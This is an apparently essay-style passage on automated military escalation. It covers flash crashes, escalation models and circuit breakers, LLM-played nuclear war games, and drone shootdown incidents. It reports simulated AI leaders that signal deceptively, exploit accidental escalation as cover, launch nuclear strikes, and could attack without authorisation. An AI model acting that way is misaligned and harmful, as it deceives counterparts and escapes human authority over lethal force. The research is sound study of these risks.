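It was also unclear for years whether anyone had intended any part of the crash. Regulators accused nobody of fraud in 2010. In April 2015, according to the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao. The charges included "spoofing", or placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Prosecutors took nearly five years to publicly allege that deliberate deception had played a part, even though the exchange had a record of every trade and the accounts behind it. A government under attack would have far worse records and much less time to determine whether the attack was intended.

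### From share prices to missiles

Scharre compared the Flash Crash to war in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), pointing out that nobody can halt a battle the way regulators can halt trading in a share. *Flash Wars*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes both flash crashes and flash wars as chain reactions.

A simple model shows when such a chain would grow. Suppose that each reply in the strait is *g* times as strong as the one before, so the *n*th reply is *g* to the power *n* times as strong as the opening shot. If the sides reply every two seconds and an officer can use a veto only after sixty seconds, *n* is 30 by then. The table gives the strength of the latest reply at that point, relative to the opening shot, for this and two other speeds.

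| Time between replies | Replies in 60 seconds | If g = 0.9 | If g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3 | 73% | 1.3 times |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 4% | 17 times |
| Half a second | 120 | Almost nothing | About 93,000 times |

Whether the exchange escalates depends on the response rule, though speed makes escalation hard to stop. At *g* = 1.1 and a reply every two seconds, the violence doubles about every 15 seconds, so the officer's veto comes much too late. At *g* = 0.9 the exchange dies down without him, and faster replies only end it sooner. It would still do harm, because the shots fired in the minute would add up to nearly ten times the opening shot.

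Neither side controls *g* alone. Suppose the northern batteries reply with 1.5 times the force they receive and the southern frigates with 0.6 times. Each pair of replies then multiplies the force by 0.9, and the exchange fades. If the south raises its setting to 0.8, each pair multiplies the force by 1.2 and the exchange grows, although the south still sends back less than it receives. A navy cannot tell whether its own settings are safe without knowing its rival's, which the rival is unlikely to reveal. Scharre similarly told 80,000 Hours that even systems that do well in tests may interact with an enemy's in unexpected ways.

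The model leaves out physical limits on escalation. A frigate would run out of missiles long before its fire had grown 93,000-fold, and a successful shot may destroy the launcher that would have replied. The model also measures violence on a single scale, though one missile on a capital city could matter more than a hundred fired at sea. It assumes that every reply answers a real attack, but in 2003 the Patriot system's software reported missiles that did not exist.

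Its least realistic assumption may be that *g* stays constant. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied every regular trade in the main E-mini contract on 6 May and the three days before. On those earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, which pushed it further in the same direction. Slower firms known as market makers did the opposite. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how the high-frequency traders managed their holdings as the price collapsed. They concluded that these traders worsened the crash but did not cause it.

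Nearly the same trading rules had therefore produced three ordinary days and then helped to produce a crash. On 6 May a very large sell order met few offers to buy, so each sale moved the price further than on the ordinary days. Calm periods could mislead militaries in the same way. Two navies might find that incidents between their machines always die down during routine patrols. But in a crisis, with more ships close together and more batteries switched on, a single shot could draw return fire from several ships or batteries at once.

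### What markets have and adversaries lack

The Chicago exchange could force all E-mini traders to stop at the same time, but nobody could force both the frigate and the batteries to stop. And unlike the worst trades, which the exchanges could cancel that evening, the deaths of nineteen sailors can't be undone.

A market crash also tends to reverse itself, because low prices attract buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how quickly buyers returned once E-minis were cheap. In war, weakness may attract further attacks instead.

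The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A firm that stops trading during a crash removes a buyer the market needs, whereas a battery that stops firing reduces the violence. The firms' separate pauses damaged the share market on 6 May, but similar pauses might calm a military clash, provided the other side did not take advantage of them.

### Decision time and travel time

Ships and missiles also move far more slowly than sell orders. The time between replies is the time it takes to decide plus the time the weapon takes to arrive, and automation shortens only the decision time. In the table, the missiles' 20-minute flight time is an example Scharre gave to 80,000 Hours, and the other times are invented.

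| Type of attack | Who decides | Time to decide | Time to arrive | Replies in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile | People | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.4 |
| Long-range missile | Machine | 1 second | 20 minutes | 3 |
| Attack on a computer network | People | 5 minutes | 1 second | 12 |
| Attack on a computer network | Machine | 1 second | 1 second | 1,800 |

Automation speeds up the missile exchange by a quarter and the network exchange 150-fold. Scharre's estimates follow the same pattern. He thinks a missile exchange might take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, even with advanced AI. But he says Russian cyberattacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds, and he expects cyber attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner than other forces do.

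A missile's long flight does not guarantee useful deliberation. The government that fired it usually cannot call it back, and the government under attack may spend the whole flight working out what is coming. A fast exchange between automated systems could also set off a slower one fought with missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that autonomous systems in conventional forces could affect nuclear stability in unanticipated ways. For example, if an automated cyberattack unintentionally spread into the computers that control a country's nuclear weapons, the country's leaders might take that as preparation for a first strike.

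Decision time is also the limit in close-range defence, when a missile is seconds from a ship. An interceptor that destroys only the incoming missile gives the enemy no new attack to answer, so the exchange ends. In the strait, the frigate kept the exchange going by firing at the launcher. A navy could therefore let machines intercept missiles but require an officer's approval before anyone fires at the launcher. Interception would still risk escalation, because a system that mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did, attacks somebody who had not fired.

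### A trading pause for weapons

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a shared pause rule for individual shares. Under the rule they adopted, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price has moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that traders would not race to get ahead of each other.

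These rules have limits even where one authority can enforce them. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news broke. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the rules brought in after 2010 proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

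The five-second pause on 6 May gave people almost no time to understand what was happening. It helped because it interrupted the selling while buying interest recovered. A computer triggered the pause, which supports the case for automation, since a person watching the price could easily have reacted too late.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those for individual shares. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he likes the idea of "human circuit breakers", which would limit what an autonomous system can do before a person has to act to keep it going. In the strait, each side might let its machines fire back three times and then require an officer's order, so the exchange would stop after at most six replies. At *g* = 1.1, the last reply would be about 1.8 times as strong as the opening shot. Without the limit, replies would be 17 times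 as strong after a minute.

Even if only the north adopted this limit, it could end an exchange with machines that only return fire, because once the northern batteries stopped, the frigate would have no fire to return. The pause would also give the north some evidence of what the south intended. If the southern fire stopped too, it was probably automatic, and if it continued, somebody might have ordered it. A government cannot rely on this fully, because an attacker might pause to make an attack look like a malfunction.

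An enemy who knows about the limit could fire a fourth missile and expect no response. Exempting the interception of incoming missiles from the limit would reduce that danger, but a ship would still have to wait for permission to destroy a launcher that was firing at it. A pause that bound both sides would need an agreement between them, and Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout once fighting has started.

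### The fear of losing quickly

Governments may reject even a short pause if they think it could make them lose the war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat, which he considers a potentially large risk to crisis stability. A state that fears losing in the first hour has a reason to automate even if it does not trust its machines, and in a crisis it has a reason to fire first.

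An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure to automate works. Suppose winning a clash is worth 100 to either of two states. If neither or both have automated, each wins half the time. If only one has, it wins 80 per cent of the time. When both have automated, there is also a 2 per cent chance of a flash war in which each loses 1,000, which lowers each state's expected result by 20.

| | Rival does not automate | Rival automates |
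|---|---|---|
| State does not automate | 50 | 20 |
| State automates | 80 | 30 |

Each state expects a better result if it automates, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and expect 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by holding back.

The outcome changes if the chance of a flash war is 4 per cent. Two automated states would then expect only 10 each, so a state whose rival had already automated would do better to keep people in charge and accept 20. But each would still want to automate first. Convincing leaders that the danger is real might therefore stop both states from automating, or it might make each hurry to automate before the other.

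The pressure is probably weaker in most armed forces than in finance. A trading firm finds out every day whether faster programs make money, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight a war. He also finds that senior American officers want to keep people in control because they know machines make mistakes. Losing to a faster machine might change their minds, but most of them have not had that happen recently.

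Cyber operations are closer to trading, because attacks are frequent and both sides soon learn what works. Even there, Scharre thinks defenders may be slower than attackers to trust unpredictable software, since a defensive program might classify the staff as the weak point and lock them out of their own network.

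## War games and simulated crises with machine decision-makers

Researchers have to simulate crises to study how automated forces would behave in them. Some put people in command of imaginary machines, while others let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions and study the reasons the models write down. The most detailed of these simulations, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions of Kennedy's ExComm. If machines can reason about a crisis at that length, some deliberation may remain even when people are removed from the decision.

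### People in command of machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes an early game set in a future in which China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. The players commanded forces, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

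Before the game, Wong and her colleagues speculated that robots might destroy only each other, and that nobody would care or even notice. But the fighting escalated until it killed people, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage.

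The players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as a government might announce that it had switched on its batteries in a strait. Another government could understand such a signal, but its machines might not. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially those meant to calm things down.

Burgess Laird explains in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) how autonomous weapons might misread an opponent's intentions. If an army reduced its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

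Laird's scenario is an argument rather than a result of the game, and the game itself is limited evidence. Nobody had forces like these in 2020, so someone had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave. If a game's designers expect machines to act fast and follow instructions literally, the game will probably produce escalation that is fast and literal. The players' conduct is better evidence, because real people decided to use autonomy settings as a threat.

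### The first games with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which language models made all the decisions. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 days. The countries chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with neither.

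Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2-Chat-70b and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated at first and were prone to arms races, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the answers they prefer. The other four may have escalated less partly because of that training, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

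In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human national security experts. In their scenario, American and Chinese forces confront each other in the Taiwan Strait, and the Americans have a new AI weapon. The players first advise whether the weapon should fire automatically or only help with targeting. They then learn that the president let it fire automatically and that it misfired, causing Chinese casualties. Finally, they recommend what to do next. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

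All these models are several generations old. Payne also objects that such experiments are too short or too simple for players to build a reputation and learn from each other. That criticism applies more to Lamparth's two-move game than to Rivera's 14-day one.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, who works at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The two imaginary states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. President Alpha is a young Harvard graduate with more nuclear warheads, while Premier Beta is an unpredictable party veteran with a much larger army.

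On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then declared what it intended to do, which Payne calls its signal, and chose an action that did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the next turn. A model could therefore build or ruin its reputation through its signals, but its opponent could not use a signal to prepare for the move it described.

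The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Payne gave the models descriptions of the rungs but not the numbers he used for scoring.

| Value | Rung | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | The state withdraws unconditionally and pays reparations |
| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | The state wages all-out war without nuclear weapons |
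| 125 | Nuclear signalling | The state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical nuclear weapon hits a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical weapons hit their targets, and the state threatens worse |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | The state targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | The state prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance |
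| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Nuclear weapons hit the capital and population centres |

Payne counted a signal as honest if the action fell within 50 points of it. GPT-5.2 met that standard 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's actions below 200 points matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents could see this in the record of past turns, but Payne finds that they did not adapt.

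The best-known result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's count seems to include every action scored at 450 or more, although the actions scored at 850 and 950 are threats. If so, a game in which one side threatened cities but nobody fired a nuclear weapon would count as nuclear use, and the true rate may be lower. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times.

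Nuclear strikes and threats at this level rarely made the opponent back down. In one of Payne's counts, the opponent de-escalated after 4 of 28 such actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action any model took was a return to the start line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

The rules help to explain this. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory, usually in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side could also win by destroying the other's capital, unless the other chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. The models could follow the territorial balance from turn to turn. All seven scenarios also described defeat or weakness as a disaster. In one, four regional partners would defect to the rival if the leader seemed indecisive, and in another, defeat meant imprisonment or execution. A model that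 acted on these instructions had little reason to concede anything.

The models played very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond 125.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the models knew this. The win–loss records in the table exclude games a model played against itself.

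| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Average rung without a deadline | Average rung with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline, with the median of the highest rungs it reached rising from 175 to 900. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then struck and won. Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban.

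The deadlines may not explain all of the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One briefing warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and the other faced annihilation. Another mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons and then said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but he thinks the deadlines are the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently enough across the scenarios.

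Even if he is right, the deadlines limited the number of moves, not how long a model could reason about each one. GPT-5.2 could write as much on turn 15 as on turn 1, so its last-minute strikes are poor evidence about machine speed. They look more like how Moltke acted in 1914, when he feared delay.

### When an action goes further than the choice

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a rung of 125 or higher, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three rungs. The chance rose with the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation. The simulation informed that model of the accidental escalation, but showed its opponent only the resulting action.

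In Payne's war games, the accident rule escalated a model's chosen action on 46 turns, spread over 18 of the 21 games, and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. It described the campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation turned it into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini deliberately chose the third war. The distinction between a chosen war and an accidental one is easy to lose even with the full record. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war in games where his main text attributes it to the accident rule.

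No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Some tried to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

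That judgement may be too harsh on the models. Payne's figures imply that the models exceeded their signals by 50 points or more in roughly 105 of about 650 actions. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, more than half of the surprises would still have been deliberate. As with warning systems, the base rate matters, so an opponent with no other evidence was right to suspect intent. The models' habit of bluffing had made real accidents harder to recognise, and would also have made an honest explanation hard to believe.

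The rules made accidents look deliberate, but it is less certain that accidents had the same consequences as deliberate escalation. Payne gives examples of opponents misreading accidents but does not compare how strongly they responded to accidents and to intended escalation. The models could have used their public statements to clear up a mistake, as Kennedy did in 1962 over the plane that strayed into Siberia, but none tried.

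### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter argue that such results have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment, starting from the neutral scenario, with Mistral-7B, a small model. They chose it because its developers had done little to train it against harmful answers, which should make it hard to restrain. They then tried two simple changes, lowering the model's temperature (a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word) and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

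Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. The table gives the average score per country over ten simulations of each version.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
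| Ask the model to reflect on balancing its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, the countries took about six nuclear actions in the ten simulations combined, but they took none when prompted to reflect on de-escalation. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version, but on the last day it was about 40 per cent lower with the most effective changes than with none.

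Both reflection prompts asked for private thoughts of under 250 words, so the amount of reflection was similar. The difference in results seems to have come from what the model was told to reflect on. The calmer result is therefore hard to credit to the model's own judgement, because a person had already decided that it should think about de-escalation.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that users of one small model could make it much less aggressive in one game. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could have scored very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it faced a different model. A government that feared losing in the same way might remove the sentence about de-escalation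 before a real crisis.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and held no demonstrations. When they then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

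Payne looks for the source of escalation mainly in the models, and other writers blame training texts full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson suspect the goals that researchers set, but they ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their games also allowed free moves, while Payne's used a menu. To separate the causes, they propose a few hundred runs with a single version of one model, varying the goals and the menu independently.

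Running such games more times would not make them realistic. A biased model will repeat its bias across runs, and researchers have no record of nuclear war to check its decisions against. Results can also go out of date quickly. Payne expected that newer versions, which might behave differently, would soon replace the three models he used, and they have.

### Whether a machine can deliberate

Payne's models seem to do much of what people do when they deliberate. According to the briefing in one game, Claude's enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours. Claude began by returning its forces to the start line, noting that its intelligence had significant gaps and that "acting on potentially flawed intelligence could trigger the very nuclear exchange" it was trying to prevent. Petrov reasoned similarly about his satellites. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini decided that its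 opponent's repeated warnings were hiding final preparations for an attack and launched a full strategic strike on the fourth turn.

Gemini's strike followed from a stated aim, a forecast and a comparison of options. This challenges the argument that war without human deliberation has the structure of an accident, because that argument assumes that if people do not choose the escalation, nobody does. If Gemini had controlled real missiles, "malfunction" would have been a poor description of the strike. One could reply that only people can deliberate, but that would save the argument only by defining deliberation as human.

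Fast decisions can also involve this kind of reasoning. The models wrote about 1,200 words per player per turn, which would take a person an hour or more and a language model perhaps a minute. A machine might therefore deliberate when there is too little time for a cabinet to meet. Neither a person nor a machine could do so in the strait, where the frigate's defences fired back within two seconds.

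Sceptics can answer that the models' written reasons may not have caused their actions. Payne had each model write an assessment, then a forecast, then its choice, so that it could not invent the first two afterwards, but this order does not prove that one step caused the next. Some of his evidence suggests a connection. Claude wrote that it would threaten cities without destroying them, and it never went above 850. But in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 repeatedly noted that its restraint was losing it territory and then chose restraint again.

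Other experiments add to the doubt about models' explanations. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model playing France was apparently reproducing history rather than responding to the game. Elbaum and Panter cut escalation by almost half by making the models' choice of words less random, which suggests that some of the escalation had little to do with reasons. Human explanations are unreliable too, as Sazonov's were in July 1914. But his colleagues could question him and observe his behavior over years, while an update can change a model's behavior overnight.

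Another objection is that a model has nothing to lose. Payne thinks intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, whereas his models usually discussed nuclear weapons as one more instrument of policy. A model could repeat the Tsar's moral objection to mobilising without feeling any dread. But fear does not always restrain people. The crew of the *Vincennes* feared for their lives, which probably made them quicker to mistake an airliner for an attacking fighter. Comparing models with human players in war games cannot easily settle the matter, because the humans face no real losses either. League and Dawson also note that war games make people readier to act than they would be in reality.

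The objection that nobody authorised the choice is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the models' reasoning were genuine. The generals who shot down the U-2 over Cuba deliberated too, but their shot counts as accidental escalation because they lacked the authority to order it. If a model reasoned its way to an attack its government had never considered, that attack would also count as accidental escalation, although the model, unlike the generals, could not be tried in court.

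Suppose a language model commands the southern frigate in the strait and has a minute to respond when the northern battery shoots down the frigate's drone. The model concludes that the north is testing the south's resolve, and it sinks two northern patrol boats to protect the south's reputation. The ship's log contains a clear motive, a forecast and a plan. A northern investigator who read it would find an intention to attack, but the southern government could truthfully say it never intended to attack.

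The south might try to close this gap by authorising the model in advance and giving it a goal, such as keeping the strait open. That would make the government responsible for what followed, but it would not mean anyone had weighed whether to sink two patrol boats. It could also make the sinking more likely. In League and Dawson's games, the players kept finding ways out of the crisis until the researchers told one of them what it had to achieve.

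## Drones shot down and a missile fired by mistake, 2019 to 2022

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and in March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. Either incident could have started a fight between hostile states. In both cases, people on the receiving side had a day or more to work out what had happened, and neither the United States nor Pakistan responded with bombs or missiles.

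### A strike prepared and called off

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk with a missile near the Strait of Hormuz at 4:05 a.m. on 20 June 2019 (the evening of 19 June in Washington). The Global Hawk, a large, unarmed drone used to watch the sea and coast from high altitude, cost about $130 million. The Iran Primer (2019) collects statements from Iranian officials, who said the drone had entered Iranian airspace with its identification equipment turned off and despite radio warnings. An American commander said it was about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, well outside territorial waters.

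The Guards apparently had time to deliberate too. According to Middle East Eye's *Iranian press review*, their aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that Iran had sent four warnings, one of them ten minutes before the shot. He added that his forces could have hit an American P-8 patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board, but chose not to.

President Donald Trump told reporters later that day that he found it "hard to believe it was intentional" and guessed that "a general or somebody" had made a mistake (Iran Watch, *Remarks by President Trump and Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada*, 2019). He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard the drone.

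Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019), in *‘How Many People Will Be Killed?’*, reconstruct the rest of the day from more than a dozen sources. Trump consulted congressional leaders. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, warned that Trump could "bumble" into a war. John Bolton, the national security adviser, wanted a strike, while the television presenter Tucker Carlson privately advised against one. Military advisers settled on a plan to attack three sites in Iran. By Trump's account, he then asked how many people would die, was told 150, and decided that this was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

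Parts of this story are doubtful. Trump tweeted that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due, but he told NBC that he had never given final approval and that no planes were in the air. A senior official said planes were. The Associated Press, in a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), also questioned the timing, since a president would normally receive a casualty estimate much earlier. But Bolton's memoir supports the reason Trump gave. In the passage quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, Trump objects to "too many body bags" and calls the strike disproportionate. Bolton thought the reversal was the most irrational thing he had ever seen a president do, so he had no motive to invent a respectable reason for it.

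On the day he called off the air strike, Trump retaliated by approving a cyberattack that knocked out a database the Guards used to target oil tankers, according to *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019). Earlier reports summarised by Axios (2019) described the target as the computers that controlled Iran's rocket and missile launchers.

Trump was probably wrong to suspect that a rogue general was behind the shot. The head of the Guards called it a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", and The Washington Times (2019) pointed out that Hajizadeh's story of sparing the P-8 was hard to reconcile with that theory. Three days after the shootdown, Vice President Mike Pence still said the administration was not convinced that Iran's leaders had authorised it, according to The Iran Primer. Hajizadeh conceded that "a general or some operators" might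 have been behind the American intrusion.

In 2019 Washington believed, or at least claimed, that what was probably an attack was an accident, whereas Tehran had taken an accident for an attack in 1988. Trump may not have believed this, but blaming an unnamed general made it easier to avoid punishing Iran's government. Such doubt, whether sincere or merely convenient, can restrain a leader only if he has time to voice it before his forces respond.

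### Seven teams and two aircraft

Lin-Greenberg, who argued that leaders rarely stumble into wars, has also studied how states respond to losing a drone rather than a crewed aircraft. He begins with two incidents from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. In November Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison suggests that losing a drone provokes less retaliation, but Russia may instead have retaliated in November because the jet was the second aircraft it had lost.

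*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reports seven war games designed to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 American national security professionals to teams of three to five, each playing a military planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally's territory, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

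| Recommendation | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | None | All three |
| Sending forces to recover remains or wreckage | One, "if easy" | Two |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force instead of strikes | All four | None |

Seven games are too few for most statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but a simple calculation gives the probability of this result arising by chance. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

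The recorded discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Even so, the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg expected about looking weak, and one threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The crewed-aircraft teams showed some restraint. One chose to hit hangars, partly to avoid casualties, and another chose a single missile site rather than the whole air-defence network.

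Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived and been rescued. Grief or anger over a death therefore cannot be the only reason. Officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whatever happens to the crew.

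He described the games in *Game of Drones* (2019), published five months before Iran shot down the Global Hawk, so he did not fit the theory to that case. But all the players were American, and most decisions of this kind belong to politicians. His own evidence also includes a case from 1969, when North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane, killing the 31 Americans aboard, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

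The studies support an argument for taking people off the aircraft, but they provide much less evidence about taking people out of the decision. The Predator in the scenario had a human pilot on the ground, and human planners had half an hour to consider whether the loss of a machine justified a war. In the strait, the southern frigate had also lost only a drone, and a government that stopped to think might well have let the matter go. The frigate's automated defences fired because they detected a launch, regardless of what the launch had destroyed.

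### More frequent clashes

Governments may take greater risks with aircraft they are willing to lose. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they make it look less risky. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In a talk on *The Remote Revolution*, summarised by Vercesi (2026), he argued that an "escalation control effect" makes drone incidents less likely to grow into wars, but a "moral hazard effect" leads to more of them because leaders are not putting their own people in danger. He also reports a war game in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they did not expect retaliation.

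Whether drones make war less likely overall depends on how much they reduce the chance that an incident leads to war and how much they increase the number of incidents. If losing a crewed aircraft led to war four times in a hundred and losing a drone only once, drones would reduce the risk of war only if they caused fewer than four times as many incidents. The seven games cannot show whether this is the case, because each began after the aircraft had been shot down. The publisher's summary of Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) therefore overstates his findings by saying they "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg is more careful in the book, where he calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic", as quoted in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

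Events in the Gulf in June 2019 offer some support for both effects. On 6 June Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen shot down an American Reaper drone. A week later Iran fired at another Reaper and missed, and a week after that it destroyed the Global Hawk. If Hajizadeh told the truth about the P-8, the Guards chose the drone because it had no crew. The lack of a crew also made the American response milder, because Trump thought 150 deaths too many for an unmanned aircraft.

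Similarly, in Europe in 2025, NATO countries usually tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace. But when three Russian jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

Restraint may also weaken after repeated losses, which Lin-Greenberg concedes could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. Each incident also gives both sides another chance to misjudge how much the other will tolerate. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk, Bolton warned that nobody had given it "a hunting license in the Middle East", which made sense only if he feared Iran might think it had one.

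In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener draws a different lesson from Lin-Greenberg's book, arguing that distance weakens the accountability that makes a democracy's use of force legitimate. A public that loses no pilots may not ask why its government keeps getting into fights, so human involvement may lose one of its benefits even while people still make every decision.

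### A missile without an order

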